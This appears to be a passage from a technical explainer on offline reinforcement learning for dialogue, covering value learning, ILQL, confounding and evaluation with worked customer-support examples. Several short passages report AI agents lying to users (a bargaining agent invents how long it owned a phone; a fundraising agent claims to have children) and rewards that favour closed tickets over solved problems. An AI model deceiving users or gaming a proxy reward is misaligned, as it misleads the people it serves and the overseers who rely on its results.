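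Levine explained this with a technical support team in which some experts are good with people and others with computers. A friendly expert asks an angry customer about their day, lifts their mood, and then gives the wrong answer. Other conversations show that customers in a good mood stay patient through a long repair. An algorithm could connect these facts, a process researchers call *stitching*, and calm the customer before working through the repair, even if no expert in the log did both.

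Suppose a log contains equal numbers of conversations by two workers. One opens in a friendly way, which leaves the customer calm 80% of the time, but is poor at repairs. The other is a skilled repairer with a curt opening that leaves the customer calm only 20% of the time. The chance of solving the case depends on the fix and on the customer's mood:

| | Calm customer | Angry customer |
|---|---|---|
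| Skilled fix | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Unskilled fix | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The friendly worker solves 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34% of cases, and the curt worker solves 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. Someone who combined the friendly worker's opening with the curt worker's skilled fix would solve 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, but the log contains no such conversation.

### Copying the log or its successes

A model that imitates this log behaves like each worker half the time and solves 38% of cases, the average of the two.

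The developer could instead train the model only on conversations that ended well, which researchers call filtered imitation. Of every 76 successes, 34 belong to the friendly worker and 42 to the curt one. A model that reads the whole transcript and continues in the style it began with will therefore copy the friendly worker 45% of the time and the curt worker 55%, and will succeed in 38.4% of conversations. The filter helps so little because both workers succeed fairly often, and because the friendly worker's successes still include poor repairs that happened to work. A Decision Transformer prompted for a success would do no better, because it also predicts what the workers did in successful conversations.

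Another option is to score each opening by the average result of the conversations that began with it. The friendly opening scores 0.34 and the curt one 0.42, so the model opens curtly, applies the skilled fix and solves 42% of cases, the same as the better worker. The averages are accurate, but the poor fixes that followed the friendly opening lower its score.

### Value functions and the Bellman update

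Value learning estimates the worth of a reply separately from what people in the log happened to do next. It uses two functions. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward after reply *a* in state *s* if the policy π chooses every later reply. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total if π chooses this reply as well, so it is the average of *Q* over the replies π would give. *Q* − *V* is the *advantage*, or how much better a reply is than the policy's average reply.

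The two functions obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

In words, a reply is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state *s′*, averaged over the ways the other person might respond. If the policy always gives the best reply from then on, the equation becomes

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

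To train with this equation, the algorithm takes one recorded step, computes the right-hand side from its current estimates, and moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards the result. In a support conversation only the last step earns a reward, so the estimates for the last reply become accurate first. Further updates then improve the estimates for earlier replies, working back towards the opening.

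In the example, with γ = 1, the calculation starts with the fix. The best fix for a calm customer is worth 0.9 and the best for an angry customer is worth 0.3. The openings are then worth

$$Q(\text{friendly}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

$$Q(\text{curt}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

The model opens in a friendly way, applies the skilled fix, and solves almost twice as many cases as the better worker.

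| What the model learns from the same log | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all conversations | 38% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 38.4% |
| Average result of each opening | 42% |
| Full value learning | 78% |

### Whether two calm customers are in the same situation

The figure of 0.9 for a calm customer came entirely from the curt worker's conversations. In a log of 1,000 conversations, the curt worker handled 500 and had a calm customer in 100 of them. The skilled fix solved 90 of those 100 cases. Value learning then applied this figure to customers whom the friendly worker had calmed.

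That step works only if the model treats a calm customer as the same situation no matter who calmed the customer. The transcripts differ because one contains a friendly greeting and the other a curt one. If the model treated them as different situations, it would find only unskilled fixes after a friendly greeting. The value of a calm customer after that greeting would then be 0.4, and the value of the friendly opening would fall back to 0.34. Full value learning would choose the curt opening and solve 42% of cases.

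Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* that value learning loses its advantage over Decision Transformer when histories branch like a tree and never rejoin, because there is then nowhere to join one history to another. They suspect that dialogue generation is such a case. It is if states have to match exactly, since a state includes everything written so far and long conversations hardly ever match word for word.

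However, a neural network can apply what it learns from one conversation to another with different wording, if the calm customers in both produce similar internal states in the network. Levine expected pretraining to provide such states. The customers' situations also have to be similar, and the transcript may not show whether they are. Customers who stay calm with a curt worker may just have easier problems.

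### One step of improvement or several

*One-step* methods estimate values under the behaviour in the log and then choose the best reply, while *multi-step* methods keep recalculating the values as the policy improves. Averaging the results of each opening is a one-step method, but a better one could also have solved the support example. Once the model groups calm customers together, it can value them by their average result, whichever fix they received. This is 0.5 for calm customers and 0.26 for angry ones. The friendly opening then scores 0.45 and the curt one 0.31, so the model chooses the friendly opening and then the skilled fix.

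The extra steps matter when most people fail to follow up on a good move. Suppose some workers ask which devices lose the connection. The one in ten who use the answer solve 90% of their cases, while the rest ignore it and solve only 30%. The question then has an average value of 0.36, so a one-step method would rank it below a list of remedies that works half the time. A multi-step method values the question at 0.9, because it calculates that value as if the model will use the answer.

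*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) recreates this trap in Wordle, a game in which players have six attempts to guess a word. The researchers combined games from three artificial players. The first played well, the second made the same first two moves and then played badly, and the third was mediocre throughout. One-step values favoured the mediocre player's moves, while the researchers' multi-step method favoured the strong player's. The multi-step method also did better on games that people had posted on Twitter, which nobody had designed to expose the difference.

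### Limiting the maximum to replies in the log

The maximum in the Bellman equation covers every possible reply, including ones that aren't in the log, which the network may overrate. Methods for dialogue differ largely in how they limit this maximum.

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) considered only replies that a language model proposed. They trained a seller on bargaining dialogues in which crowd workers played buyers and sellers for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, or −20 if the talks ended in a rejection. For each step in the data, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model wrote five possible replies, and the update used the one that scored best. In use, the system paired five new replies with five prices and chose among the 25 combinations according to their *Q*-values.

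CHAI got better prices and closed more deals than earlier reinforcement learning systems, but this comparison doesn't show whether it bargained better than the people it learned from. In one sample conversation, it told a buyer it had owned the phone for only a month, a claim that was not in the advertisement. The reward depended on the price and whether the sale went through, and did not take honesty into account.

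Snell and colleagues avoided generating replies during training. Their method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), treats each token as an action and trains *Q* and *V* with two losses. The loss for *Q* is the squared error in the Bellman equation:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The loss for *V* takes the place of the maximum:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[w\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\kappa & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

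Both expectations are over steps in the log. If κ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and *V* settles at the average value of the recorded actions. If κ is higher, the loss penalizes underestimating a good action more than overestimating a bad one, and *V* rises towards the value of the best action in the data.

In the example's log, 400 calm customers received a fix worth 0.4 and 100 received a fix worth 0.9. For these customers, *V* would be 0.50 at κ = 0.5, 0.75 at κ = 0.9 and 0.88 at κ = 0.99. *V* approaches 0.9 as κ approaches 1, and the algorithm never has to estimate the value of a fix that nobody tried.

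The method fits *V* to *Q*'s estimates, not to the raw results of conversations. *Q* averages over the different ways customers responded, so *V* moves towards the values of replies that are good on average. Fitting *V* directly to results would skew it towards replies that were merely lucky, which is also a weakness of filtered imitation.

### Sampling from the learned values

ILQL doesn't train a separate policy. A second model imitates the log, and the developer adjusts its probabilities at the moment of sampling:

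$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\lambda\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the imitation model and λ controls how much weight the values get. In the example, if each fix were a single action, an imitator that responded only to the customer's mood would give a calm customer the skilled fix 20% of the time. This rises to 75% at λ = 5 and 97% at λ = 10.

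The imitation model gives some probability even to very unlikely tokens, whose *Q* values may be wrong. Snell and colleagues therefore add a small third loss that lowers *Q* for tokens other than the recorded one. They also tried the more common approach, training a new policy on the data with weights based on the advantage, but its best result was slightly worse and it was far more sensitive to the training settings.

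The sampling rule has the same form as the formula for the best RLHF policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) note in *Q-SFT* that the sampling rule also maximises a score under a limit on KL divergence. The two differ in the score and the starting model.

| | RLHF | ILQL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The reference model, usually trained on chosen demonstrations | A model that imitates the whole log, good and bad |
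| Score | A reward model's prediction of which reply people would prefer | The expected result of the rest of the conversation |
| Strength of the score | 1/β | λ |
| When the adjustment happens | In training | At sampling, so the developer can change it afterwards |

Like RLHF, ILQL can make a support worker's rare good question more common, but it is unlikely to suggest a remedy that no worker ever mentioned. Its new behaviour comes mainly from how it orders moves already in the log. It can therefore outperform the best worker, up to the level the workers could reach together if each handled the part of the conversation they were best at.

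### What ILQL gained in practice

The main dialogue test used Visual Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which one speaker can see a picture and the other asks questions about it. The agent asked the questions and lost a point for every turn in which another model couldn't identify the picture from the conversation. During testing, a model from earlier research answered the questions.

Snell and colleagues then changed the goal. In a second version, the agent lost two more points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". A third version also penalised other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell". The agent could not control those answers directly, so it had to learn which questions led to them.

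| Method | Original goal | Penalty for yes/no answers | Penalty for all brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered imitation | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the original goal, ILQL scored within the margin of error of every other method, and Snell and colleagues say the recorded questions were already close to the best possible. With the penalties, ILQL did much better than the imitator, because the people in the data had asked many yes/no questions and had no reason to avoid them. The agent trained with the yes/no penalty did only slightly worse on the original goal, scoring −5.41.

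Most of the improvement didn't need several steps either. One-step values closed more than nine-tenths of the gap between imitation and ILQL when only yes/no answers carried a penalty, and nearly nine-tenths in the stricter version. The remaining gap in the stricter version, about one point, is the best evidence in this test that repeated updates help in dialogue.

In a second test, models learned to write Reddit comments from a set of 4 million. A toxicity filter gave each comment a reward of 0, −5 or −10. Imitating all the comments averaged −3.51 and imitating only the non-toxic ones averaged −0.74, while ILQL and the one-step method both scored 0. These two methods apparently learned what to avoid from the toxic comments, which filtering removes. When the training reward was instead based on whether people had upvoted a comment, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the one-step method 6.23,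 according to a model that predicted upvotes.

ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary imitation, and it needs two networks to generate text. Snell and colleagues warn that it may not work when the data is very poor. On the yes/no version of Visual Dialogue, a well-tuned adaptation of CHAI did about as well as ILQL, but it was more sensitive to its settings and less than half as fast.

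### When value learning beats imitation

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which offline reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort. Their analysis depends on *coverage*, which they measure with a number *C*. For each pair of situation and action, they divide how often the best policy would reach it by how often it appears in the data, and *C* is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 when the data comes from the best policy, and grows as the data leaves out more of what that policy would do.

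In the support example, the best policy reaches "calm customer, skilled fix" in 80% of conversations, while the log contains it in 10%. This is the largest ratio in the example, so *C* = 8. If the model doesn't group calm customers together, it treats a skilled fix after a friendly greeting as a separate case, which the log never contains. The ratio is then infinite, and the guarantee for value learning no longer holds.

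Let *H* be the effective length of the task, *S* the number of possible situations and *N* the number of recorded steps, and suppose that the total reward in a task can't exceed 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, the researchers' upper limits on the shortfall from the best policy are:

| Method | Upper limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Imitation | $\frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}$ |
| Cautious offline reinforcement learning | $\sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}$ |

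The first term for imitation doesn't contain *N*, so a bigger log of the same mediocre conversations won't reduce it. But both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as the log grows. These are worst-case limits for simple algorithms that treat every situation separately, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

If the data comes from a perfect expert and the task has no helpful structure, value learning has no advantage over imitation. All the errors then come from situations missing from the data, and neither method has data on what to do there. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in this case, no offline method can guarantee a result better than imitation by more than logarithmic factors.

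Value learning can still do better than imitation on expert data if only a few decisions matter. In one of their examples, a robot can cross an open space in many ways but must steer precisely through a narrow tunnel. Rewards quickly show which actions are good enough in the open, whereas an imitator has to learn the expert's exact choices everywhere. A support conversation may be similar if many greetings would work but the diagnosis has to be right. Value learning can also have an advantage when the starting conditions in later use differ from those in the data.

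The case for offline reinforcement learning is strongest when the task is long and the data is imperfect but varied. Kumar and colleagues showed that its shortfall from the best policy grows at most with the square root of the task's length, if the data contains enough of the situations that policy would reach. The corresponding limit for imitating the same amount of expert data grows in proportion to the length. Imperfect data can be more useful than expert data because it shows what happens after a mistake and how to recover. Filtered imitation loses part of this benefit by discarding the failures, and one-step methods fall behind when good actions are rare in the log.

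The researchers tested these predictions in mazes, robotics and Atari games. On three simulated robot tasks, offline reinforcement learning with data that included failed attempts succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, while imitation with the same amount of expert data succeeded 15% to 33% of the time.

The results with human demonstrations were much closer. On four robotics tasks demonstrated by human experts, tuned offline reinforcement learning had the higher average on two and imitation had the higher average on one, with overlapping margins of error. Both methods failed completely on the fourth. Without tuning, offline reinforcement learning generally did worse than imitation. In one maze, it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 53% for imitation, and tuning raised that 21% to 56%.

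Support logs have several of the favourable features Kumar and colleagues describe, such as mixed quality, many turns and a single reward at the end. But none of their experiments involved conversation, and a maze offers far more chances to return to the same place than a conversation does.

### Mixed results in dialogue

Sodhi and colleagues tested offline reinforcement learning on records of customers talking to service agents, including more than 10,000 retail conversations. The reward was 1 if the model's reply meant roughly the same as the human agent's, and 0 otherwise. The best offline method raised the share of matching replies from 27.6% to 32.1% on the retail data, and by about 1.5 percentage points on conversations about film tickets. A model that earned this reward every time would only repeat what the human agents meant. The experiment covered one reply at a time, so it didn't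 test whether offline reinforcement learning improves a whole conversation.

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, simplified the problem by treating each reply as a single action with an immediate reward. From each reply's reward, they subtracted the reward expected from the reference model's replies to the same prompt, and they trained only on replies with a positive difference. Because the test is relative to the prompt, a good reply to an easy prompt may fail it even though an ordinary reply to a difficult prompt can pass. On a dataset of assistant conversations, the test removed about a third of the replies that people had marked as the better of two.

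In a second experiment, they trained models on Reddit replies that users had voted down. The best of these models scored 3.18 out of 5 on a mixture of automatic measures, close to the 3.28 for the best model trained on upvoted replies. But the two sets of replies were closer in quality than their votes imply, since reference models that simply imitated them scored 2.87 and 2.93. The method makes only one step of improvement to individual replies and can't combine turns from different conversations into a better one.

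*Q-SFT*, a paper from late 2024, reports that offline reinforcement learning did not reliably beat imitation across dialogue tasks. It suggests that this was partly because of how earlier methods used pretrained models. ILQL adds untrained output layers for *Q* and *V*, and their training targets shift as the estimates change. *Q-SFT* instead uses the language model's own token probabilities as value estimates. Training raises a recorded token's probability according to its estimated value and divides the remaining weight equally among the other tokens. The paper proves that, for any action whose value isn't negligible, the resulting estimate lies between $Q^*\pi_{\text{data}}$ and $Q^*$, so any error is an underestimate.

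*Q-SFT* tested its method on Twenty Questions, using 100,000 games in which GPT-3.5 played both sides. The player lost one point for each question that wasn't a correct guess, and the average score in the data was −17.3. A 345-million-parameter model trained to imitate the games also scored −17.3. ILQL scored −14.2, and Q-SFT scored −13.1, about the same as GPT-3.5 prompted to reason before asking. Both offline reinforcement learning methods clearly beat the average game in the log, though no people took part in those games.

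### Value functions for large models

Training a large model with these methods is expensive, and developers can often use the strongest models only through an interface that doesn't allow such training. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) instead trained a small value network to guide GPT-4. An inexpensive language model first summarises the conversation so far, describing what the participants think instead of repeating their words. Another model turns the summary into a list of numbers for the value network. Two conversations in which the participants reach the same state of mind through different words should therefore give the network similar inputs, which stitching requires.

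GPT-4 proposes a strategy and generates four possible outcomes, two good and two bad. The network estimates the probability that the strategy will lead to each outcome, and GPT-4 can then revise its plan. In one conversation about a charity, GPT-4 planned to describe the charity's achievements to a sceptical donor. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would remain unconvinced, and GPT-4 revised its plan to offer financial accountability reports.

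The value network for the donation task learned from 2,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5 tried to persuade a simulated donor to give up to $2. The average donation was $0.21. GPT-4 raised $0.54 when prompted to reason first, $0.78 with a slow search through simulated conversations, and $0.87 with the value network. In the party game Avalon, a value network raised GPT-4's win rate from 21% to 47%. Each decision took about 6 seconds, compared with 62 for the best search method.

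When the researchers replaced the imagined outcomes with an ordinary value estimate, a single number for the chance of success, donations fell to $0.53, no better than with GPT-4 alone. It is unclear from this test how much of the gain came from the learned probabilities and how much from GPT-4 considering what might go wrong. Because GPT-3.5 also played the donors in the tests, the results may not carry over to real people.

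Other recent methods avoid long-range value estimates. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) uses recorded conversations to train a model to take the initiative in goal-oriented ones. It replaces value functions with supervised targets based on what happened later in each conversation, on the grounds that errors about unseen questions can spread through the Bellman updates and make them diverge. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) multiplies the imitation loss by the reward, and reports major gains over ordinary imitation and DPO on simulated question-answering conversations. Such methods are easier to train, but they can lose the ability to stitch. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, weighting by it is the same as imitating only the successes, which would solve 38.4% of the support cases.

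Developers can also let a model practise instead of learning from a log, so that it can try moves no recorded negotiator made. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that learned to bargain with the economic result of each negotiation as its reward. On new test cases, it earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4.

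In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used a value model to improve a mental health chatbot by a single step, and more users came back in a live trial. In earlier simulated tests, optimizing only for whether users came back had achieved less than half the gain of optimizing for a mixture of predicted behaviours, because the predicted chance of a user coming back barely differed between replies. The study's data recorded how users reacted to a chatbot's replies, which logs of people talking to each other don't contain.

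## What a log of human conversations cannot show

Value learning can outperform everyone in a log by combining their best moves, but only if it correctly estimates what each move leads to. A log can make those estimates wrong in ways that more conversations of the same kind won't correct.

### Replies that nobody gave

The maximum in the Bellman equation tends to select overrated replies that nobody in the log gave. Suppose the staff's usual fix for a fault works 60% of the time, and the log has enough cases to establish this. The value network also estimates the success rates of 20 fixes that nobody has tried. Each would actually work 40% of the time, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 68%, so the policy will usually choose an untried fix that is worse than the usual one.

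*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the mistake then spreads to earlier steps, as the maximum picks out an overestimate and the Bellman update carries it back. A question that leads to this point in the conversation will also look better than it is. An agent learning online would soon try the overrated fix, see it fail and lower the estimate. Offline, no record contradicts the estimate, and *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the error can be arbitrarily large for actions far from the data. Techniques that steady the estimates in online learning, such as double Q-learning, help only slightly offline, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

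The usual solution is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the log. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several ways to do this. Developers can constrain the policy directly, much as RLHF penalises drift from the reference model. They can train the value function to give a lower bound on the true value instead of a best guess. Or they can train several models and penalise any action on which the models disagree.

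This caution can also rule out good replies. Suppose one of the 20 untried fixes would work 90% of the time. If nothing in the log distinguishes it from the other 19, any penalty large enough to exclude them will exclude it too. Penalizing disagreement between models allows small departures from the log, because the models' predictions tend to agree about a reply that closely resembles recorded ones. But somebody has to try a really new remedy before an algorithm can learn how well it works.

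### What the worker knew

A log can also mislead about replies that staff gave thousands of times. Suppose a refund raises every customer's satisfaction by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the customers are about to leave the company, and the staff can tell which ones, perhaps from the account history. They give refunds to most of these customers and to few of the others, but the transcripts don't mention why.

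| | Share given a refund | Satisfaction with a refund | Satisfaction without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers about to leave | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other customers | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average in the log | 50% | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Of the customers who got refunds, 90% were about to leave, so their average satisfaction is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55. Of those who got no refund, 10% were about to leave, so their average is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. A learner that has only the transcripts will estimate that refunds lower satisfaction.

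In fact, the exact reverse is true. Average satisfaction would be 0.75 if the company gave everyone a refund and 0.55 if it gave nobody one. The log's average is 0.65. An imitator that couldn't tell who was about to leave would give refunds to a random half of customers and also average 0.65. A policy based on the learned values would stop giving refunds, and satisfaction would fall to 0.55, so offline reinforcement learning does worse here than copying the staff. A bigger log would only make the two misleading averages more precise.

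Statisticians call a hidden cause of both the action and the result a *confounder*. If customers had typed that they were thinking of leaving, the learner could compare results separately for those who were and those who weren't, and would find the gain of 0.2 in both groups.

Without that information, we can't tell from the log whether refunds raise or lower the average. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) mentions methods that assume nothing about the hidden cause and calculate only the range of results the data allow. In the example, half the customers got refunds and averaged 0.55. The other half could have averaged anything from 0 to 1 with a refund, so refunds for everyone would give an overall average between 0.275 and 0.775. The same reasoning gives 0.375 to 0.875 for no refunds. The effect of a refund could therefore be anywhere from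 −0.6 to +0.4.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of doubt into a penalty. The method compares models of the world that all fit the log but differ in their hidden causes. In one model of the refund log, refunds might lower everyone's satisfaction by 0.2, while another might include a hidden group of customers about to leave. The more the models' predictions about an action differ, the more the algorithm penalizes that action. Pace and colleagues report that this produces better policies, but they say it reduces the bias rather than removing it.

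A small randomised experiment can measure an effect that even a large log can't. If the company tossed a coin to decide refunds for a few hundred customers, those about to leave would be roughly as common among customers who got a refund as among those who didn't, and comparing the two groups would show the gain of 0.2. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) proves a related result for logs of people using language models, where a user's hidden state affects both which model they choose and how well it serves them. Randomised experiments combined with simulated model outputs are enough to work out how good the outputs are, and adding the log only makes the estimates more precise.

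That proof assumes that a model's reply depends only on the conversation it receives and on chance. This is reasonable for a language model that has only the transcript, but not for a support worker who can also see the customer's account. Hidden causes are therefore a greater danger in logs of conversations between people than in logs of conversations with a model.

### When a model treats its own reply as evidence

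Hidden causes can also mislead a model in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a model that imitates the refund log offers a customer a refund. The model has no information about who is about to leave, so the chance that this customer is leaving is still 50%. But 90% of the customers who got refunds in the log were about to leave, so the model will continue as the staff did with departing customers, perhaps by pleading with a contented customer to stay.

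Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They distinguish it from the error in the refund averages, which concerns the effect of other people's actions, though both involve a hidden variable. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the box the expert opened always held one.

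In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact and *a* the action. Someone watching an expert choose *a* should update their belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(a)}$$

For the refund, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. But if a model chose *a* without access to θ, its own choice is not evidence about θ, so the probability it assigns to θ should stay at *P*(θ), which is 0.5. What happens next, such as the customer's answer, can still be evidence about θ.

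Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice. With that error corrected, it found the best machine in all three. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the uncorrected model clearly became more likely to repeat its early choices.

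An expert could teach the model to avoid this by saying what they would do at each point the model reaches. A log can't supply that, because once the model's reply differs from the worker's, the customer's recorded answer no longer applies. Another conversation in which a worker gave the model's reply may involve a customer in a different hidden state, so the problem would remain even if the log contained every possible conversation.

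The hidden fact matters less when the customer's own words reveal it, as they often do. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a separate model to infer the hidden variable from everything observed so far. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends learning the structure of the task offline, which takes a lot of data, and then removing the delusion with a little online training.

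### Closed tickets and solved problems

Even if the transcripts contain every relevant fact, learning from them still requires a record of how each conversation turned out. Companies often record something easier to observe instead, such as whether a support ticket closed.

Suppose customers write in about broken laptops, and a ticket closes automatically if the customer doesn't write again within a week. One reply walks the customer through a repair, which works 60% of the time. Half of the customers it doesn't help write back, so 80% of these tickets close. Another reply refers the customer to the manufacturer. This solves the problem only 20% of the time, but 90% of the customers it doesn't help give up, so 92% of these tickets close. Offline reinforcement learning that rewards closed tickets will favour the referral and use it more often than the staff did.

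The result of a more careful automatic check can still differ from customers' judgments. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of service agents. A conversation passes the test if the company's database ends up in the expected state. The participants rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful, and 33% of the passing ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and manner were nearly the same whether or not the conversation passed.

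Part of the disagreement arises because a single pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, or allow for a different but acceptable solution. The people playing customers could also be wrong, because they couldn't check the database when told that a flight was booked. A company can improve its records by phoning a random sample of customers weeks later. In the ticket example, 100 calls for each reply would be enough to expose the referral.

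Good outcome records are also rare outside business. When Hong, Lin and colleagues wrote *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), they knew of only two curated collections of real conversations in which one person influences another's feelings or opinions, each with about a thousand dialogues. In one, people in distress rated the strength of their emotion before and after talking to a supporter. In the other, one person tried to persuade another to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children.

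### Testing a policy before anyone has talked to it

After training, the developer needs to know whether the new policy is better than the staff, but the log contains none of the new policy's conversations. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate its results from conversations held under the old policy. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded conversations that the new policy would be more likely to produce:

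$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}\right]R_i$$

Here *N* is the number of conversations, $R_i$ is the outcome of conversation *i*, and $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the staff's policy. Nobody wrote down the staff's probabilities, so the developer has to estimate those as well.

The weights become extreme in long conversations. Suppose that at each of five turns, the new policy gives its preferred reply 90% of the time, while the staff gave that reply 10% of the time. A conversation with all five preferred replies gets a weight of 9⁵, or 59,049, but occurs on average once in 100,000 logged conversations. A log of 10,000 will probably contain none. If it contains one that ended in success, the estimated success rate will be over 590%.

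The method fails for the policy that combined a friendly opening with a skilled fix. No worker did both, so every recorded conversation gets a weight of zero, and the method estimates a success rate of 0% instead of 78%. Hidden causes bias this method's estimates too. For a policy of giving everyone a refund, it would estimate satisfaction at 0.55, when the true figure is 0.75.

A developer can use the learned value function to estimate results instead, but the same overestimates that shaped the policy will also inflate its test score. A trial with real people avoids these problems, but detecting a rise in the success rate from 42% to 47% by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,500 conversations under each policy. Some of those customers would also get worse service. Developers therefore often use language models to write fictional conversations or play the customer.

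### Rewriting weak replies in hindsight

Hong and colleagues used language models to add better replies to a log. They reasoned that it is easier to see what someone should have said after reading how the other person reacted. Their method, hindsight regeneration, works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks three weak replies and suggests a better version of each. In one charity conversation, it suggested replacing a request for "any amount" with a suggested first donation of $1.
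2. The method keeps the conversation up to one of those points and inserts the new reply. Another language model, which has learned from the original log, writes the rest of the conversation for both sides.
3. A language model estimates the outcome of the new conversation, using examples from the log as a guide.
4. ILQL, the value-learning method for language models, learns from the original and rewritten conversations together.

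Hong and colleagues trained the model in the second step on the log because off-the-shelf models portrayed people as too agreeable and too formal. They also trained a version on the least successful quarter of the conversations, so that some of the imagined people would be hard to win over.

They tested the method on both collections. For each task, 15 people talked to each agent three times. The charity agents also each had 400 conversations with simulated donors, played by GPT-3.5.

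| Agent | Donation from real people | Donation from simulated people | Fall in negative emotion (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a reasoning prompt | $0.51 | $0.40 | 1.2 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best conversations after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 | 1.4 |
| ILQL on conversations GPT-3.5 imagined from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 | 1.1 |
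| ILQL on original and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 | 1.7 |

The leading agents received nearly the same average donations from real people. Individual donations to the hindsight agent had a standard deviation of $0.75, so a lead of 5 or 6 cents from 45 conversations is meaningless. The result for emotional support is more encouraging, and people also rated that agent's help 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the next best. But 15 people is a small sample, and neither study compared the agents with human supporters or fundraisers.

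The hindsight agent's clear lead came with simulated donors. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of unfriendly and sceptical characters among those donors, because the hindsight agent handled such characters better. For example, when a user called donations a waste of money, it answered the objection, while prompted agents tended to give up. However, GPT-3.5 both suggested the improved replies and simulated the donors, so the agent may partly have learned what persuades GPT-3.5. The reward also did not measure honesty, and in one sample conversation the agent told a parent that it had children of its own.

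Rewriting conversations adds new replies to the data, but the reactions to those replies are still predictions. Levine and colleagues warned in their 2020 tutorial that a learned model of the environment makes much the same errors on unfamiliar actions as a value function does. A model trained on the refund log would also wrongly portray customers as dissatisfied after a refund, because refunded customers in the log were usually dissatisfied.

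### Practising on simulated users

A simulated user lets a model try its own replies and get an answer to each, without exposing real customers to its mistakes. But the model will learn whatever works on the simulator, as an experiment at Facebook showed.

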